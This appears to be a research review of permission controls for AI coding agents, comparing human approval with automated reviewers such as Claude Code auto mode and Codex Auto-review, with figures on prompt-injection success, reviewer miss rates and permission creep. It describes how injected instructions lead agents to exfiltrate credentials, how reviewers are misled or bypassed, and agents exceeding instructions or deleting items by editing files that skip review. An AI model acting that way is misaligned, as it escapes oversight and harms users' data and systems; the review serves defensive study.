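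On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and only 1.0% with it. On another benchmark, ASB, Progent cut the share from 70.3% to 3.9%. Agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. To imitate a careless user, Shi and colleagues used an approver that accepted every expansion of access. Most of the protection therefore came from the model that wrote the rules. On AgentDojo, the first set of rules alone cut the rate to 2.5%.

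Refusing every expansion gave the best security of the automatic settings. Human review reduced successful attacks to zero, but Shi and colleagues assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness, who would never allow payments to arbitrary recipients. Ordinary users of Progent may do worse.

Only 6% of proposed changes on AgentDojo were expansions, but an approver could still be needed often because a task can involve many changes. With ten changes per task, each with an independent 6% chance of being an expansion, about 46% of tasks would need at least one approval. The 6% figure also depends on what agents can do from the start. Shi and colleagues allowed non-sensitive, read-only tools in advance, so agents never had to request them. Allowing less in advance would lead to more requests, while allowing more would leave more room for data drift, which no approver would see.

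### What a vault would add to these tests

Agents in the drift tests already had the extra tools, whereas an agent using a vault would have to request access first. Having to ask might deter it, or the request might become a routine step. None of these experiments compares agents that already have access with agents that must request it.

Progent does include approval, but an approved expansion of access has no time limit within the task and doesn't count against a budget. Like the other tests, it starts over with each task. The experiments therefore can't show whether leases and budgets change what agents ask for, or how quickly a baseline grows over months of work.

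The experiments reveal a weakness in using past leases to propose additions to the baseline, as Parkinson and colleagues' audit does, because drift tends to recur on the same tasks. When Cao and colleagues ran the three models most prone to drift several times on the same tasks, a task that led to drift in one run did so in about 83% to 86% of runs. If an agent looked up voters' profiles for every poll, its lease record would look just like that of an agent that needed them.

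Before accepting such a proposal, an owner could withhold the permission for some of the agent's tasks. If those tasks still succeed, the agent was using the permission without needing it, and the owner can leave it out of the baseline.

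## Experiments comparing human approval with automated approval

When an agent asks for something its rules don't already allow, a person or an automated reviewer has to decide. The best-documented automated reviewers are auto mode in Anthropic's Claude Code and Auto-review in OpenAI's Codex, both of which are coding agents. Both companies have published error rates for their own products, and Anthropic has also tested people on the same dangerous commands. Auto mode did much worse when independent researchers tested it.

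According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), by 12 November 2026 interactive Claude Code sessions started in auto mode on every plan. A developer who wants to approve actions personally now has to switch to manual mode.

### What auto mode reviews

According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent may always read and search files without review. It may also edit files inside the project folder, because the developer can check those edits later in version control. Any other action, such as a shell command, a web request or a call to an outside tool, goes to the reviewer, a separate model.

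According to Anthropic's settings guide, a developer's rules that forbid an action or require a person's approval take effect before the reviewer decides anything. Narrow allow-rules let matching commands skip review, but auto mode suspends allow-rules so broad that they would let the agent run any code.

The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Auto mode withholds the agent's explanations so that the agent can't argue for a bad action. It also withholds the results of tool calls because they can contain injected instructions. (A separate check scans those results and warns the agent about suspicious ones.) Withholding the explanations and results also deprives the reviewer of some useful facts. For example, if the agent tries to cancel a computing job that the user never named, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked the job up or made it up.

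The reviewer first makes a quick decision to allow or block an action, with instructions to block when in doubt. It reasons through the case and decides again only if the first decision is to block. Its more than twenty default rules cover actions such as mass deletion, scanning stored credentials for usable tokens and changing the agent's own permission settings. By default, Anthropic sets it to trust only the working folder and the remote repositories already linked to the project, so the agent can't write to a team's cloud storage until somebody adds it to the settings.

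When fixing the build, the agent could read and correct the code without review, but the reviewer would check the command that pushes the fix to GitHub. The reviewer's default rules allow a push to the branch the session is working on, but not directly to the main branch.

When the reviewer blocks an action, it gives the agent a reason, and the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, auto mode returns to manual approval. If no one is available to approve actions, as when a script started the session, Claude Code stops.

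### What Auto-review reviews

Codex runs its agent in a sandbox that limits which files it can change and, by default, blocks network access. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that the reviewer considers only requests to act outside the sandbox, for example to reach a website or edit files elsewhere. Likewise, if the settings already permit a call to an outside tool, Codex makes it without review, even if the tool uses a powerful stored credential.

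The reviewer is itself a Codex agent. It receives tool call results and the main agent's visible updates, but not the main agent's hidden reasoning, and it can look things up before deciding. This gives it more information than auto mode's reviewer has, but also exposes it to any text injected into the tool call results.

After a denial, the agent must find a materially safer way to continue or ask the user. Three denials in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews, end the agent's current turn. The user can overrule a denial, but this override is much narrower than a saved allow-rule. It covers only one retry of that exact action, and the reviewer can still refuse the retry.

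*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates OpenAI's own use of automated review with 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The other 720 would each have interrupted a person under manual approval, but went to the automated reviewer instead, which denied seven. The agent found another way to continue in four of those seven cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

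### A test of 1,053 people

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest direct comparison of people with an automated reviewer. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command did not run, even if the tester approved it.

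The testers blocked 13.6% of the dangerous commands and auto mode blocked 89%. Anthropic also gives the number of commands on which only one of the two was right, so the rest of the table can be calculated by subtraction.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If each command had needed approval from both a tester and auto mode, the two together would have caught 943 of the 1,053 commands, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than auto mode alone. The testers blocked 15% of the commands that auto mode caught, but only 5% of those it missed.

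Anthropic doesn't report how many safe commands either side blocked in this study, which matters because a reviewer that refused every command would have scored 100%.

Human testers also blocked the dangerous command less often later in a session, about 17% of the time when they met it early and about 5% after they had answered 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed flat. Each tester met only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people at different points, not the same person over time. Fatigue would explain the difference, but the testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest.

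*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that, because of fatigue, a system that sends people 500 requests a day may be less safe than one that sends five, since each routine request uses some of a reviewer's limited attention. Anthropic's figures fit this argument, but they also suggest that sending fewer requests isn't enough, because the testers approved about five of every six dangerous commands even early in a session.

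### How far the testers resemble real users

The testers were working on somebody else's code in a test environment, where a destructive command would not have harmed them. A developer who sees a command to delete their own database has a stronger reason to stop and is more likely to recognise the database's name. On the other hand, the testers knew someone was watching their work, which may have made them more careful than usual.

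Real users also have defences that the study didn't measure. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who use coding agents, found that those who watch the agent's output and interrupt it when necessary pay less attention to approval requests. Some of them might miss a dangerous request but notice earlier that the agent is making a mistake. Watching may not be reliable, though. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a controlled study with 36 participants, found that people were often highly confident while missing defects that an agent had silently introduced.

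An experiment with approval prompts shows that the testers' 13.6% isn't a fixed limit on human attention. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 unpaid volunteers to approve or deny 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. In one scenario, the user has allowed an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor, and the agent asks to send a file it built earlier from the raw invoices. The recipient and file name look fine. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt.

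| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The same, plus the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

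Even with the shortest prompt, the volunteers stopped 45% of unsafe requests, more than three times the rate in Anthropic's study. But their only task was to judge requests, and half the requests were unsafe. Anthropic's testers were also coding and saw one dangerous command among dozens of ordinary ones, which is closer to everyday use.

Better information helped, mostly by showing more facts. The gain from rearranging the facts was uncertain, with a 95% interval from 20 points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. At 33 seconds each, reviewing 50 requests would take almost half an hour, and few developers would keep reading that carefully all day. Many current prompts also leave out the necessary facts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files, found that approval prompts show the command but not what it will do to the files.

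Anthropic also compared the two kinds of approval in real sessions from May and June 2026. A model graded sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. These users were working on their own projects, which answers one objection to the tester study. But they weren't randomly assigned to a mode, and those who chose auto mode may have been doing different work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't show how often harm occurs in either mode overall.

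There is fairly strong evidence that people miss most dangerous prompts when they routinely click through approvals, but only weak evidence that they do so when carefully reviewing a few important actions. Anthropic still recommends that a person review high-stakes changes to production systems.

### The companies' own error rates

An automated reviewer can mistakenly allow a dangerous action or block a safe one. The table covers dangerous actions that were allowed in tests by the companies and by Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation that worked with Anthropic.

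| Reviewer | Dangerous actions in the test | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, March 2026 | 52 real cases of an agent exceeding its instructions | 17% |
| Auto mode, March 2026 | 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 5.7% |
| Auto mode, after Apollo Research's attacks | Synthetic attacks inserted into real coding sessions | 7% |
| Auto-review, April 2026 | Synthetic cases of an agent exceeding its instructions | 9.7% |
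| Auto-review, April 2026 | Synthetic prompt injections | 0.7% |

Anthropic called the 17% miss rate "the honest number" because the cases came from real work. But there were only 52 of them, so the true rate for similar cases could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

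Auto mode blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's employees. Its quick first check alone would have blocked 8.5%. The slower second check removes most of these false alarms, but with it auto mode misses 17% of the actions that should be blocked, up from 6.6% with the first check alone.

Even a 0.4% false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than correct blocks, because dangerous actions are rare. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 actions are dangerous. At the March rates, auto mode would block about eight of those and about 40 safe ones, so five of every six blocks would be mistakes. This helps explain why a blocked agent first tries another approach. A person who reviewed every block would soon learn that most were mistakes.

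Apollo Research spent two weeks attacking auto mode and shared some of the successful attacks with Anthropic. Anthropic then gave the reviewer more information about its surroundings, such as whether a repository is public. In a retest that included both the attacks Anthropic had seen and a separate set it hadn't, misses fell from 12% to 7%. On the unseen set, auto mode caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught, so the improvement wasn't limited to the attacks Anthropic had seen. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes the campaign as a pilot for developing its methods.

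OpenAI's most quoted figure, that Auto-review approved 99.1% of requests to leave the sandbox, measures convenience. Trębacz and colleagues checked how often the reviewer agreed to requests that users had approved in March 2026. If those users approved dangerous requests as readily as Anthropic's testers did, some of the agreement could be shared mistakes.

The safety figures come from synthetic cases. Auto-review denied 90.3% of those in which an agent was exceeding its instructions, and 99.3% of prompt injections that tried to run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data. The second rate drops to 90.2% if the test also includes destructive deletions and data tampering, although OpenAI's researchers often agreed that the extra cases Auto-review allowed weren't serious. They also found ways to mislead Auto-review during adversarial testing, and they warn against treating it as a security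 guarantee.

In a study commissioned by Anthropic, Trajectory Labs tested Anthropic's auto mode and OpenAI's Auto-review on 72 prompt-injection scenarios, with ten attempts at each. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. Most of that gap comes from the agents rather than the reviewers. With no reviewer, attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time on average against Anthropic's latest models and 19.03% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. Auto-review therefore stopped about two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, while auto mode had almost none to stop. OpenAI has since updated its reviewer.

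### Why a stress test found 81% missed

In April 2026, *Measuring the Permission Gate* by Ji, Li and colleagues found a far higher miss rate. The researchers gave Claude Code 128 requests to clean up old code branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or delete stored files. The user's goal was always clear, but its limits often weren't. For example, a user might ask the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" when similarly named jobs belong to other people or other tickets. The researchers decided in advance which items the agent was allowed to act on.

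The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something. A second model judged whether each was authorized, and a person who checked 50 of its judgments agreed with 44.

| Actions | Unauthorized | Of these, allowed | Authorized | Of these, blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed | 91 | 64 (70.3%) | 69 | 22 (31.9%) |
| File edits that skipped review | 51 | 51 (100%) | 42 | 0 |
| All | 142 | 115 (81.0%) | 111 | 22 (19.8%) |

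More than a third of the actions never reached the reviewer, because the agent made them by editing files in the project folder. The test environment kept its lists of jobs and stored files there. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting something, it often edited the list instead, without trying to avoid review. Auto mode lets edits inside a project through on the assumption that they are harmless and easy to undo, which doesn't hold for a file that controls a live system.

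The skipped edits explain only part of the gap, because the reviewer still missed 70.3% of the actions it did consider. Most of the difference from Anthropic's 17% comes from the choice of tasks. Ji, Li and colleagues deliberately placed permitted and forbidden items side by side. Telling them apart requires information about who owns a job or which ticket it belongs to, which would be in the tool results that auto mode withholds from the reviewer. Anthropic's 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee had denied the action or somebody had flagged it later, so they probably lean towards mistakes that people notice.

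The 81% miss rate also depends heavily on tasks that involved deleting stored files, which accounted for 78 of the 115 misses. Without those tasks, the miss rate would have been 64%, which is still high. The reviewer blocked more actions in tasks that involved production systems, which lowered its miss rate from 88% to 75% but raised its false alarm rate from 9% to 35%.

Ji, Li and colleagues say that their figure doesn't contradict Anthropic's and shouldn't be taken to represent ordinary use. They tested one agent model, and Anthropic has since changed the reviewer. But their result is the better guide for vague requests where the possible targets look similar. A team that gives an agent a credential for a shared system shouldn't rely on this kind of reviewer to restrict the agent to its own items. A narrower credential would restrict it more reliably.

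### Judging a command by its effects

A command can do things that its text doesn't reveal. For instance, "clean up and rebuild" may delete temporary files in one project and source code in another, depending on a settings file. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on such cases. The experiments used GLM-5.3-Flash, a Chinese model, as the agent and an OpenAI model as the reviewer, so the results apply more to auto mode's design than to Anthropic's product.

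On 682 coding tasks that invite some specific harm, the harm occurred in 14.8% of runs with auto mode and 19.7% of runs with no approval. On 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool secretly destroys a file, the harm occurred in 62.7% of runs with auto mode and 71.6% with no approval. These differences are modest, and part of them may be due to the software around the agent, which was different in the runs without approval, rather than to the reviewer.

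Wu, Chen and colleagues' system, Caper, first runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace. The reviewer then reads a short report of what happened and keeps or discards the result. When Caper replaced auto mode's reviewer, with the same agent and reviewing model, harm fell from 14.8% to 10.0% on the first set and from 62.7% to 6.9% on the second. Within Caper's own software, giving the same reviewing model the report reduced the share of harmless versions of the second set that it blocked from 61.8% to 1.0%.

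Caper helps less with the actions agents need vaults for. It can undo changes to local files but not a sent message, so it runs its trials with the network off. A request that uses a stored GitHub token would appear in the report as an attempted connection, and the reviewer would still have to guess what the request would do. Wu, Chen and colleagues didn't test Auto-review. By default, Auto-review reviews only requests that leave the workspace, so most of the harms in their tests would never have reached it.

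### Predicting what a user would allow

Auto mode and Auto-review apply much the same policy to everyone. Another approach is to predict what a particular user would decide. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, recruited 205 people in the United States and asked them to train an imaginary personal assistant. For each piece of data, such as a passport number needed for a flight booking, participants chose whether to always share it, share it once, withhold it once or never share it.

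The predictor, Permission Assistant, combines a language model given the user's earlier decisions with a method that finds people who decided similarly. It predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly. It granted 15.2% of the requests that users would have refused and refused 14.8% of those they would have allowed.

The predictor's accuracy sounds better than it is, because a program that always said yes would have matched the users' decisions on 69% of the requests in the data. With no record of a user's past decisions, the predictor was right 66.9% of the time, slightly less often than that program, though it did refuse many requests the program would have granted. With one to four earlier queries, its accuracy rose to 77.7%.

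Wu, Yang and colleagues also left out the cases in which users chose to share or withhold only once, which made up more than half of the answers. Those cases, in which people wanted to decide again next time, may be harder to predict.

The predictor can also be limited to requests where its confidence is high. It was then right 94.4% of the time, but it handled only 25.9% of requests and left the rest to the user. A vault could use such a predictor for familiar, low-risk requests, but people would still have to answer most of the others.

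*Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?* (2025) reached a similar figure with real smartphone apps. Using 14,682 permission decisions, it found that language models agreed with the majority of users in up to 86% of cases.

Matching users' decisions is a doubtful goal for automated approval if users decide badly. In Wu, Yang and colleagues' study, 97% of participants shared unnecessary data at least once. When participants wrongly believed the assistant needed the data it requested, they shared it 78% of the time. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue instead of preference. A predictor that perfectly imitated Anthropic's 1,053 testers would approve 86% of dangerous commands.

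*Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared Permission Assistant with auto mode by a different standard, which was whether the task needed the call. It offered each reviewer calls that 97 harmless AgentDojo tasks didn't require, and gave harmful and irreversible calls up to 27 times the weight of a harmless read. In one task, a user's rent has risen to 1,200 and the agent has to update the standing payment. Changing the payment to any other amount or checking the account balance counts as an unneeded call.

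When calls were weighted by harm, auto mode allowed 30% of the unneeded ones and Permission Assistant allowed 8%. A list of permitted tools for each task, with no limits on how the agent used them, would have allowed 36%. Auto mode was tested on fewer calls, because its agent didn't always propose the ones the researchers asked for. It is also designed to stop destructive or outward-facing actions, so it would be unlikely to block an unneeded read.

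In that comparison, Permission Assistant had no record of past decisions, and it allowed 96% of the calls that the tasks needed. When Sharma and colleagues added a record, the share of unneeded calls it allowed fell to 2%, but the share of needed calls it allowed also fell, to 88%. They built the record from the benchmark's correct answers, so it contained none of the careless approvals that a real user's history would.

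## What usage data and surveys show about permissions loosening

Companies that sell agents can track permission creep over months because they can see which permissions users save and how often they approve requests. Anthropic published the most direct figures in August 2026, when it announced that auto mode would become the default in Claude Code. The figures supported that decision by suggesting that manual approval was already failing.

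### Saved rules in Claude Code

Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written at least one allow-rule for shell commands, a share that was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. About 5% of users allowed every shell command, and another 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python, which Anthropic considers essentially equivalent. That leaves about 1.5% of users with only narrower rules, so nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote at least one very broad one.

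The share of users with an allow-rule can rise without users becoming less careful, because a rule stays in the settings until somebody deletes it. If half of users have a rule and 2% of the rest write one each week, the share rises by one point a week, which is the rate Anthropic found. In terms of Little's law, these grants have no set lifetime, so they accumulate until people delete them as fast as they add them. Anthropic doesn't report how many rules each user has or how often users delete them.

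Two other figures also suggest that users loosen permissions. 62% of users had either used bypass mode, which turns off the prompts, or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. The 62% includes people who did so only once. Some bypass-mode sessions may have run in a disposable sandbox, where skipping the prompts is much less risky.

Broad rules are much rarer in the settings that people publish. *Scanning the Harness* (Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,660 public GitHub repositories with configuration files for coding agents and found a broad rule for running commands in 67 (2.5%). That is 12.6% of the repositories that had a settings or hooks file (hooks are commands that run automatically at set points). Developers may keep their broadest rules in personal settings that they don't share, in which case a scan of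 public repositories would miss most of the loosening that Anthropic can see.

Another 3.8% of the repositories had skills (reusable instructions for an agent) that approved broad sets of tools in advance. In Claude Code, that approval ends when the user sends their next message, so it resembles a lease more than an allow-rule does.

### Why a rule for Python allows almost anything

The rule `Bash(python:*)` approves any shell command that starts with the word "python". Although the rule names only one program, Python runs whatever code it receives, and that code can read and delete files, contact websites and start other programs.

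Suppose the build agent's developer gets tired of approving `python run_tests.py` and saves a rule that allows any command starting with `python`. The agent later reads an issue containing an injected instruction and writes a line of Python that finds the developer's GitHub token in a settings file and sends it to a stranger. The rule lets this command run without a prompt. A separate rule against `curl`, a common program for sending data, wouldn't stop it, because Python can send the data itself. If a vault's proxy supplies credentials to the agent's commands, the Python code can use those too.

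The code can do only what the developer's own account can do, and a sandbox can restrict it further. Without a sandbox, the rule effectively gives the agent access to nearly everything the developer can reach from that computer.

Agent makers can close such gaps for some programs. Claude Code lets users approve the file-search program `find` but still asks before `find` deletes files or runs another command. Kapner and colleagues at first overlooked this exception and had to remove 62 findings. A similar exception for Python would require reading the code each time.

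Even a single approval can cover more than it seems to. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of a prompt for `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine, but a user who accepts it authorizes whatever code is in that file.

OpenAI found that a "sizable minority" of its internal users let Codex run every command starting with "python" outside the sandbox, according to Trębacz and colleagues. One user had permanently approved a command that starts a second copy of Codex with its safeguards switched off.

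Auto mode suspends such broad rules, but they apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode. A developer who goes back to manual approval may therefore find that the agent rarely asks permission.

### What approval rates can and can't show

In March, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts. In August, it reported 97%. If both figures measure the same thing, the share of prompts that users refused fell by more than half in about five months. But Anthropic doesn't say whether it calculated them the same way, and newer models may have proposed fewer bad commands. Users who changed modes would also have dropped out of the count.

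A high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless. If one prompt in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of all prompts. Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

It also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work, so they evidently read some of what the agent shows them. But people reject plans for many reasons unrelated to safety, such as preferring a different design, while a routine command gives them little to disagree with. Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers, most of whom approved a clearly dangerous command, is much better evidence that people stop reading the prompts.

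OpenAI's internal snapshot of 10,000 actions shows how much approval rates depend on which actions need approval. Auto-review denied seven of the 720 actions it reviewed, so it approved 99% of those, while 99.93% of all actions went ahead. If OpenAI let the sandbox contact more websites, fewer requests would reach Auto-review. The agent would have more access, but the approval rate could rise or fall depending on which requests remained.

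OpenAI calls the snapshot illustrative and notes that the ratios vary with the task and the settings. It covers a single period, so it can't show whether access is widening. Trębacz and colleagues report that sessions under Auto-review stop for a person about 200 times less often than sessions under manual approval. By April 2026, Auto-review accounted for most use of Codex's desktop app inside OpenAI, measured by the amount of text processed, and its share was growing.

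### How approval changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that among Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran with every action approved automatically. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the study in February 2026. Anyone with 750 sessions must have averaged about five a day, so the most experienced group were unusually heavy users, who may have been more willing to trust the agent from the start. Claude Code also required manual approval by default at the time, so new users could only loosen their settings. Anthropic acknowledges that part of the change may come from people adjusting the product to their preferences.

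Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users (a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops). Anthropic concludes that they were moving from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. The reasons for interrupting are only limited evidence that this kind of oversight safeguards access. The most common was to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). An interruption can save a long task that is going wrong, but it usually comes too late to stop a command that copies a secret in a second.

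Claude also stops by itself. In 12% of those stops it asked for missing credentials or access, and in 11% it asked for approval before acting. A vault that supplies credentials automatically would prevent many of the stops for missing credentials, so a person would less often decide whether the agent should have access.

Loosening permissions can still be reasonable. Anthropic's employees intervened 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled over the same period.

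Anthropic also examined 998,481 tool calls made by its customers' own agents. It estimated that a person was involved in some way in 73% of the calls and that 0.8%, or about 8,000, were irreversible. People were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% of calls on highly complex ones. Claude classified the calls and sometimes marked a person as involved when no one was, so the true rates of involvement are probably lower.

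### Serious harm in flagged sessions

If people approve almost everything, letting an automated reviewer decide might reduce harm. Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions seems to show this, since serious unrequested harm occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

A model scored each session from 0 to 10 for how severe the harm was and, separately, for how explicitly the user had requested the action. Serious harm meant a score of at least 7, the level of deleting rows from a live database. The gap appeared at every severity level Anthropic tested. The sessions came only from users who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data, and Anthropic doesn't report how many there were.

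The flagging could produce this gap even if both modes were equally safe. Suppose each mode has 100,000 sessions, and 63 in each contain serious harm, all of them flagged. If the safety systems flag 1,000 manual sessions, 6.3% of those flagged contain serious harm. If they flag 2,625 auto mode sessions, perhaps because longer sessions contain more suspicious-looking activity, only 2.4% of those flagged do. Anthropic could largely settle this by publishing how many of every 1,000 sessions in each mode are harmful, counting both flagged and unflagged sessions.

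Users also chose their own mode. People who worked on live systems may have kept manual approval because mistakes there are serious, which would raise the harm rate for manual approval however well they reviewed. But if auto mode sessions were longer, they had more chances to go wrong, so the comparison may understate auto mode's advantage.

Under manual approval, people may not have approved many actions themselves. About half of users had allow-rules that let commands run without a prompt, and Anthropic doesn't say how many of the harmful actions a person approved. In March, Anthropic described auto mode as a substantial improvement for people who had been skipping all prompts, but "arguably a regression" for those who reviewed every action carefully. The data on flagged sessions doesn't distinguish careful reviewers from people who approved everything.

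### Access that nobody uses

Well before agents became common, companies were granting far more access than was used. In March 2023, Microsoft (2023) announced that identities, meaning accounts belonging to people or programs, used only 1% of their permissions across several cloud services. The figure came from more than 500 risk assessments, according to Redmondmag's *Microsoft Suggests Tracking Cloud Permissions in 2023 Report* (2023). A year later, Microsoft's *2024 State of Multicloud Security Report* (2024) put the share at 2%, using data from 2023 on 209 million identities. Microsoft gathered the later data with a product it sold for managing permissions, so it had a commercial interest in the problem.

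The 1% figure is low partly because cloud services divide access very finely. Microsoft's *State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* counts more than 40,000 permissions that an identity could hold. An administrator who holds 40,000 and regularly uses 400 is using 1%. Some unused permissions may still be necessary, such as one to restore backups after a disaster. But Microsoft classed more than half of all permissions as high-risk, so the unused ones include many that could be used to do serious damage.

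GitHub workflows are scripts that automatically test or release code. A 2022 study by Koishybayev and colleagues, cited by Parkinson and colleagues, found that 99.8% of 447,000 workflows had more access than they needed. The most likely cause of such a widespread problem is a broad default that few people narrow. If so, much of the excess access was there from the start, and leases on later additions would not have removed it.

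Neither study followed the same accounts over time, so they show that excess access is common but not that it grows. Neither was about AI agents, but the findings matter for agents because companies often give them roles designed for people. A person may never use most of a role's permissions, but in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, agents made extra calls roughly in proportion to the number of unnecessary tools they had.

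### What developers say about their own habits

Surveys and interviews can reveal motives that usage records don't show. *Let the Agent Do It?* drew on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey in which 107 answered questions about permissions. Of the 107, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time and 20.6% that they approved requests by default. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after many similar requests. Another, under pressure to deliver, approved requests without much thought.

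These answers probably make respondents seem more careful than they are. Nearly half (47.7%) said they read permission requests carefully, and the researchers suspect that more than a third have become less careful. They recruited volunteers through their contacts and social media, which may have attracted people with strong opinions about permissions.

Of those surveyed, 61.7% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56.1% said they would never give it full administrator rights. But a developer in the first group who saves a rule that lets the agent run Python has given it that access, perhaps without noticing, because the agent can then read any sensitive file the developer can open.

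People may grant broad permissions partly because of the choices they are offered. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they used "Always Allow" just to get rid of prompts. With so few people, the true share could be anywhere from 57% to 93%. When a new system, Conleash, offered participants permissions limited to a specific scope, they chose limited permissions 3.5 times as often as they did with ordinary prompts. Some of the broad rules in Claude Code may therefore exist because they were the easiest way to stop the interruptions.

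### Excess access and incidents in security surveys

In Teleport's *The 2026 Infrastructure Identity Survey* (2026), a widely quoted survey published in early 2026, 70% of security leaders said their AI systems had more access than a person in the same role would get. Most of them (51% of all respondents) said the AI systems had only slightly more. Teleport, which sells software that controls access to company systems, commissioned Eleven Market Research to interview the 205 respondents by telephone in December 2025.

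Other surveys give similar figures. In Cloud Security Alliance's *More than two thirds of organizations cannot clearly distinguish AI agent from human actions*, 74% of respondents said agents often receive more access than necessary. A possible reason is that 43% of the organisations surveyed run agents on shared service accounts and 31% let them act under people's own accounts. *Survey finds AI access controls lag behind confidence* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that only 33% of organisations gave agents least-privilege access, based on a survey of 202 leaders published by the security company Cequence and a research firm. The agreement makes the figures somewhat more credible, but all three surveys rely on the impressions of managers, who may not know exactly what their agents can reach.

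Teleport's main claim, in its press release of 17 February 2026, was that over-privileged AI systems "drive 4.5x higher incident rates". In its survey, 76% of organisations whose AI had more access than it needed reported an incident, compared with 17% of those whose AI had appropriate access. But the survey measured how many organisations had any incident, so one with a single incident counts the same as one with fifty.

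Teleport's incident rates of 76% for the over-privileged group and 17% for the other group almost certainly include suspected incidents, though Teleport doesn't say so or give the groups' sizes. Across the whole sample, 35% reported a confirmed incident and 24% only suspected one, for a total of 59%. If the over-privileged group is the 70% with more access than a person, the overall rate should be 0.7 × 76% + 0.3 × 17%, or about 58%, which nearly matches that total.

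The second group would then contain about 60 organisations, of which about ten reported an incident. Its true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 28%, still far below 76%, so chance doesn't explain the gap. The small sample matters more for Teleport's comparison of seven industries, which average only 29 organisations each.

Self-report is a more serious problem, because the same person described both the access and the incidents. A security leader whose AI system has just caused an outage has good reason to conclude that it had too much access, while one who has seen no trouble may assume the access is about right. These judgements could produce a strong link between reported excess access and incidents even if both leaders' organisations had given their systems identical permissions.

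Organisations also differ in how much they use AI, and Teleport's other comparisons suggest that this matters.

| Organisations with more incidents | Incident rate | Organisations with fewer | Incident rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI has more access than needed | 76% | AI has appropriate access | 17% |
| Confident in their AI deployment | 72% | Neutral or not confident | 33% |
| Rely heavily on long-lived credentials | 67% | Rely on them little | 47% |
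| Financial services | 84% | Retail and e-commerce | 40% |

Companies that use AI more may be both more confident and more exposed to incidents, which is a likelier explanation for the link than confidence causing incidents. Teleport suggests that financial firms report more incidents because they are further ahead in adopting AI. Heavy use could also explain part of the link between excess access and incidents, since an AI system that does more work needs more permissions. To explain all of it, though, heavy use would have to be at least 4.5 times as common in the over-privileged group as in the other. That is a large difference, so excess access may well cause some of the incidents, but the survey can't show how many.

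Teleport sponsored the survey and chose which comparison to put in the headline, and its first recommendation is to adopt the kind of access controls it sells. That doesn't make the answers false. A better study would take permissions from system records before any incident and then count confirmed incidents.

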